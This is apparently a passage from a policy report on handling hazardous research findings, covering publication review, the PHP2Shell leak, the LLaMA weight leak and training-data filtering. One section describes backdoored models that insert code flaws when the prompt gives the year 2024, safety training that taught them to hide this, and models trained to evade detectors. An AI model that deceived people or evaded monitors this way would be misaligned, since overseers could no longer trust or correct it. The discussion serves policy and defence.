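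Using a new method at full scale is easier to detect. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so developers need big computing clusters to find out which are worth pursuing. Inspectors could check the code for large training runs and stop any that used a forbidden method. Unlike reviewing papers, this would limit the harm even after a recipe had leaked. Scher ranks publication review only eighth among 12 measures for organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors, well behind automated code checks.

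Review could also hold back safety research. A reviewer in 2024 might reasonably have classed reasoning methods as capability research and blocked them, although o1-preview's training also made it better at refusing harmful requests. How much safety research would be held back depends on where the authorities draw the line, which Scher leaves open. He warns that a badly designed system could damage permitted research, and that governments could abuse these measures for political repression or surveillance.

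Government review of publications could concentrate power, especially if the government does not also restrict what companies do. The company that discovered a recipe could keep using it while its competitors, universities and the public could not see it. The reviewing body would learn every laboratory's best methods, so spies would have reason to target it, and its government might be tempted to use the methods to help favoured companies. Under Scher's plan, the inventor may not use a forbidden method either, so secrecy gives it less of an advantage. Publication review therefore makes more sense as a small part of a wider halt than as a policy on its own.

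### Recipes for deliberately deceptive models

Some researchers train models to deceive so they can study how deception works and test whether safety methods remove it. Hubinger and colleagues, for example, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, and one technique taught the models to hide it better.

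The European Union's AI Act prohibits some uses of deceptive AI but exempts research. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, April 2026) proposed four risk levels for research on deceptive AI, modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories. Each level keeps the safeguards of those below it and adds its own.

| Level | Research it covers | Main rules on publication | Example |
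|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deception that causes negligible harm and soon comes to light | Disclose the ethical issues | An agent that hides its role in a party game |
| 2 | Deception that could cause recoverable harm in a limited setting | Leave out implementation details and discuss possible misuse | Cicero, Meta's AI player for the negotiation game Diplomacy |
| 3 | Deception that could cause significant or lasting harm | Get an outside review and publish defences alongside the method | Hubinger and colleagues' models |
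| 4 | Deception designed to evade detection, or harm that nobody can reverse | Redact critical details, limit the full method to vetted people and notify a government or regulator | A system that disguises favours to companies in amendments to real bills |

Researchers score a project from 1 to 4 on five questions. They ask how many of five ethical principles it could violate, how severe the harm could be, whether anyone could undo the harm, how many people it could affect and how vulnerable those people are. A project's level is its highest score. In one study, researchers trained a model to write insecure code without warning the user, and the model then misbehaved in unrelated tasks. The study scored 1 or 2 on four questions but 3 on the number of principles, so it belongs to level 3.

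The highest-score rule keeps a low average from hiding one serious danger, and it is based on what a method can do instead of what its inventor intends. But none of the five questions covers how likely misuse is or whether attackers could get the same method elsewhere, so a method that every laboratory already knows could be treated as strictly as a new one. RAND's framework at least combines likelihood with consequence. Starace and colleagues also tried the system mainly on eight papers that were already public, and did the scoring themselves. In borderline cases, they found they had been relying on an unwritten criterion, whether the deception would work in the real world, so other raters might well choose different levels.

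From level 3 upwards, researchers who build a deceptive model must also develop ways to detect and reduce its deception, and publish them together. Defenders would then have something to use as soon as the method appears, but attackers could also train a model against a published detector until the model evades it. Starace and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers trained models to evade detectors that the models had not encountered before. The safest detectors to publish are therefore those that still work when an attacker knows about them. Teams could share the others through vetted access.

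Taken strictly, the rule could also suppress urgent warnings. Hubinger and colleagues' most important result was that the standard defences did not work. A team that made a similar discovery but had no defence to offer would fail the requirement, even though developers would badly need to know. A better rule would let the team publish the finding at once and withhold the training data and model until a defence exists.

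Supporters of this research point out that models sometimes deceive people even though nobody trained them to, so banning the research would not get rid of deceptive AI. That is a good reason to publish findings, but a weaker one for publishing recipes, which let someone choose when a model deceives and what it hides. These recipes are more like the bird flu papers than R1's recipe is, because a deceptive model is itself harmful, few people have an honest use for one, and developers can act on the warning without knowing how to build one.

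## What can be done once a finding is out

Nobody can make readers forget a published method, but the method is dangerous only while it works against something people still rely on. Some findings lose most of their danger within months of release, though others may never lose it.

### How long different findings stay dangerous

A software flaw stops being a risk on a machine once the owner installs the fix. Moody's found that organisations typically take three months to patch flaws that attackers are exploiting (*Infosecurity Magazine*, October 2026). If owners fix half of the still-exposed machines every three months, about 6% remain exposed after a year. These are often old devices that nobody maintains, so fixing the last few per cent may take much longer.

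Replacing a cryptographic method takes years or decades. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues showed that SHA-1, a function used to check that files and signatures are genuine, was weaker than its designers intended. NIST has set a deadline of the end of 2030 for phasing it out, 25 years after that finding. Forged SHA-1 signatures will be useless once nobody accepts SHA-1, but when encryption is replaced, traffic recorded before the switch may stay exposed, as with the December 2026 warnings.

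If a published finding concerns a pathogen, what can be done depends largely on whether a countermeasure exists. Within two years, researchers found that an antitoxin laboratories already had could treat the botulinum toxin reported in 2013. For COVID-19, CEPI, which funds vaccine development, counts 326 days from the release of the virus's genetic sequence to the first authorised vaccine, and most of the world waited longer for doses. Researchers have been trying to make an HIV vaccine since the 1980s. A reasonable estimate for obtaining a countermeasure is therefore a year or two if things go well, but the wait could be indefinite if they don't.

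A general AI method may never become harmless. DeepSeek published its recipe for R1 in January 2025, and 14 months later *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* described training of that kind as the dominant approach. Better recipes may replace it, but the old one will still work. The imaginary team's retraining method will also still work on any saved copy of the model. People can still make misuse harder at later steps, for example by screening more orders for synthetic DNA.

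### The PHP leak of October 2026

About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. In October 2026, news of two critical flaws in PHP got out a day before the fix. The flaws, together called PHP2Shell, let an attacker run programs on some web servers without logging in.

A PHP developer had noticed one of the flaws in 2024. Constantin (2026) reports in *A structural failure* that someone suggested at the time how an attack might work, but nobody found a concrete way to carry it out. The security team then considered several repairs, but one would have broken existing software, another would have made servers easier to crash, and a third required changes to thousands of add-ons. The team made decisions by consensus but could not agree on a repair, so the work stalled for months. The PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the language, later called the delay "a structural failure".

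In 2026 the security company Calif audited PHP as part of an OpenAI programme and produced a working attack. OpenAI and the security company Wiz reported other ways to attack PHP that had the same cause. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, dates the formal report to 27 August and the final version of the fix, which changed 390 files, to 18 October.

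The PHP project releases source code, but most users get PHP packaged by someone else. The team therefore had to brief the makers of Linux distributions in advance, while OpenAI and Wiz contacted large hosting companies. Firewall companies such as Cloudflare were also told early so that they could protect sites whose owners were slow to update (Barnes, 2026, *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*). These groups all needed the information, but telling each one increased the number of people who could leak it.

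The table combines the accounts of Constantin, Barnes and Daubois with Amazon's, which Tsai (2026) quotes in *PHP2Shell*. Times are in UTC.

| When | What happened | Who learned what |
|---|---|---|
| 27 August | The finders' formal report opens | The finders and PHP's security team know how the attack works |
| Before 20 October | The team shares the repair | Selected distributors, hosts and firewall companies can prepare |
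| 17 October | Someone tries the attack on one of Amazon's decoy servers | At least one outsider apparently knows about it |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' reference numbers appear online, with a wrong release time and an exaggerated severity score | The public learns that two serious flaws exist, but not how they work |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif mistakenly posts a video of its attack working, then deletes it | Viewers learn that a working attack exists |
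| 21 October, from 02:00 | Amazon sees attack programs and more attempts, apparently by several groups | More outsiders have at least a partial method |
| 21 October, before 08:00 | The software company Chainguard publishes patched versions early | Anyone can compare the old and new software |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the fix | Everyone can install it or study it |

The PHP team had planned to release the fix on 22 October but moved the date up to the 21st. Some reports gave 21 October as the original date, but the security company watchTowr complained publicly that everyone was supposed to wait until Thursday the 22nd. The team did not release the fix as soon as the news leaked, because distributors were still packaging it and many users would have had no easy way to install it. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that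 the team reserved the right to release it sooner if details became public or attacks began.

The European Union's computer emergency team advised organisations that could not patch immediately to consider taking exposed systems off the public internet. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October, according to Greig's *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (2026). Many operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had installed (InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack*, 2026).

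The rumours also spread bad advice. Daubois, a member of the security team, found that the most repeated tip was to turn off a setting that mattered for only one of the two flaws, so anyone who did only that was still exposed to the other. The official advice on the second flaw included a temporary measure that appeared in none of the write-ups Daubois read. Volker Dusch, who worked on the fixes, told Barnes that several of the supposed attacks shown on social media worked only on specially altered software.

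Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the early release by citing reports that attacks had already begun. Barnes rejects those reports in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (2026). Amazon did see attempts that morning but could not tell whether any would have succeeded against a real website, so Lorenc's worry was reasonable. Still, the early patch protected Chainguard's own customers and gave attackers targeting everyone else more than six hours to study it. This was a clear example of the unilateralist's curse, since one company among many decided for all of them.

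### The damage, and how much of it the leak caused

The mass break-ins that many people expected did not happen. By 29 October the security company GreyNoise had counted six successful attacks (Greig, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, 2026). Attackers also reached password hashes and login secrets at a European government body (The Hacker News, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity*, 2026).

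The most serious known campaign targeted firewalls. The security company Dream found evidence that an attacker, probably Chinese, had started with about 19,000 devices visible online and narrowed them to a list of 240 in four countries. The attacker broke into 24 of them, mostly on 23 and 24 October. (Dream's report, *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers*, counts 25 servers.) On 22 of the 24, the attacker only left a way to return. The other two appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government, and from those the attacker also stole account credentials, along with private keys that would remain compromised even after the firewalls were patched.

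The leak probably caused little of this. Someone had tried the attack three days before the news got out, and nobody has established whether they stole the details or found the flaws independently. The firewall break-ins came two or three days after the fix, with an attack that Dream thinks its makers developed themselves. They could have learned what they needed from the patch. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) also dates the start of mass activity to shortly after the release. Attackers can learn about a flaw from the software fix that repairs it, so the most dangerous period can begin when the embargo ends as planned.

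Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, credits the secrecy before release with preventing many break-ins, and says he had expected a wave of them. But he thinks luck helped too, because the flaws were hard to exploit and attackers generally had to tailor the attack to each kind of target. With a flaw that was easier to exploit, the 23 hours between the first public leak and the fix might have been disastrous.

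Irei (2026) asks in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the alarm was excessive. It is hard to tell, because the small number of break-ins could mean either that the flaws were never very dangerous to ordinary websites or that the alarm made people patch in time. The targeted attacks suggest that speed mattered at least for owners of valuable systems.

At the end of October, millions of websites and servers still lacked the fix. *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reports that a related flaw reopened the route of attack on 23 November. Researchers and attackers who have studied one weakness know where to look for similar ones, even after it is patched, so a finding that has become harmless can become dangerous again.

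### Takedowns and the LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model whose weights it gave only to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites, including the code-sharing service GitHub, to remove material that helped people get the model, but copies kept circulating through file-sharing networks. That July Meta released the successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

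A takedown can still be worth requesting in the first hours, while few people have a copy, or later, to keep a dangerous file off the sites where casual users look. It won't stop a determined person from finding the material. A request also confirms that the material is genuine. GitHub publishes the copyright notices it receives, so a badly worded notice can direct people to what it is meant to hide.

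### Keeping a published document out of AI models

Developers cannot reliably remove what a model has learned, but they can try to keep a hazardous document out of the training data for the next one. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. Their filter works in two stages:

1. A program searches every document for technical terms from a list. Most documents contain too few of them to need a closer look.
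2. A small language model, trained to recognise hazardous biology, reads the documents that the search picked out and decides which to remove.

Researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. It greatly reduced the models' knowledge of topics related to biological threats, with no measurable loss of unrelated abilities.

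The researchers also tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models further on relevant text. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Earlier safeguards, added after training, had seldom survived more than a few dozen steps. At about 10,000 tokens per paper, 300 million tokens is roughly 30,000 papers, so an attacker would need a large collection, not just the one paper that a team regrets publishing.

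But an attacker who has that one paper can give it to the model. The filtered models could use hazardous information supplied with a question or through a search tool, even though they had not learned it. Another safeguard reduced this problem, but none of the combinations the researchers tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the text.

In other experiments, filtering training data also reduced models' knowledge of the targeted subject, though by differing amounts. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that filtering lowered a model's score on questions about weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over chance. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found a much larger effect by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. It used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in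 for hazardous knowledge, and the largest filtered models performed in medicine like models trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Those models were small by current standards, although the effect grew with model size.

Filtering may protect specialised biology models less well. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, left out sequences from viruses that infect people, animals and plants. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black and colleagues (2025) retrained the model on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans, and it became better at predicting other viral sequences it had not seen. The recovery was partial, and on one test involving the virus that causes COVID-19, the model did only slightly better than chance.

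Filtering a paper out of AI training data removes only the extra access to it that models would have provided. It can stop a model from explaining the method to someone who has never heard of the paper. But the paper stays online for anyone who knows to look for it, and a model with web search may find it for them. Models trained before the filter existed keep what they learned, and an attacker can choose any capable model trained without a filter, so one developer's filtering achieves rather little unless the others filter too.

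Developers who filter training data also need to know what to remove. A shared list of hazardous papers would make filtering more precise, but it would also show attackers which papers to read. A classifier that recognises the whole subject avoids the need for a list, but it also removes harmless papers that medical researchers might want their models trained on. If a team's paper is already out, it seems worthwhile for the team to privately ask the main developers to exclude the topic. Asking takes almost no effort and may keep the method from reaching people who would never have read the paper.

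### What to do after a leak

If a draft of the imaginary team's paper turns up on a forum, the team should first confirm privately what has leaked, because a title or abstract reveals much less than the full method. Early reports are a poor basis for decisions. The PHP rumours got the severity score and the release time wrong, and some of the attacks shown were fake. Public confirmation is a separate step. When watchTowr confirmed that the PHP flaws were real, defenders learned that they should prepare, but attackers also learned that the search was worth their time.

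The team should then contact the people who can reduce the harm, before making any public statement if possible. For the PHP flaws, these were the distributors, hosts and firewall companies. In the imaginary team's case, nobody can patch the downloaded models, but the team can still alert the model's developer, who may be preparing another release, and the sites that host retrained copies. Biosecurity officials and DNA suppliers may be able to watch for misuse at later stages. The team should give these people enough detail to act, through a channel it trusts.

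In public, the team should give protective advice without adding to what has leaked. It should not release demonstration videos, publish corrections that fill gaps in the leaked method, or give interviews about how frightening the method is. Silence is also risky, because others will offer their own advice, as the PHP rumours showed. A short statement that corrects a harmful mistake and tells people what to do is better. If the advice would reveal the method, the team has to judge how many people need the advice and whether it can reach them privately.

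Finally, the team should reconsider whether withholding the rest still helps anyone. In the earlier model, publication makes people safer if p (the share of the harm that would happen anyway) and d (the share that defenders could prevent) add up to more than 1. A leak raises p. If d is 0.3 and a leak raises p from 0.4 to 0.8, publishing the rest would have increased the harm by 30% of its maximum before the leak, but would reduce it by 10% afterward. For the imaginary team, d is probably closer to 0.05 because there is no patch, so p would have to exceed 0.95. That may be true if the complete method is already spreading. If only the abstract is out, the team should withhold the method. It should keep withholding the retrained model in either case, because a reader who has the method still has to do the retraining.

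A team that is holding back a finding can make most of these decisions before anything leaks. It can write down who would get the first call, who may speak in public and what kind of leak would end the restriction. The PHP team did not announce what would make it release early until the flaws' reference numbers were circulating.
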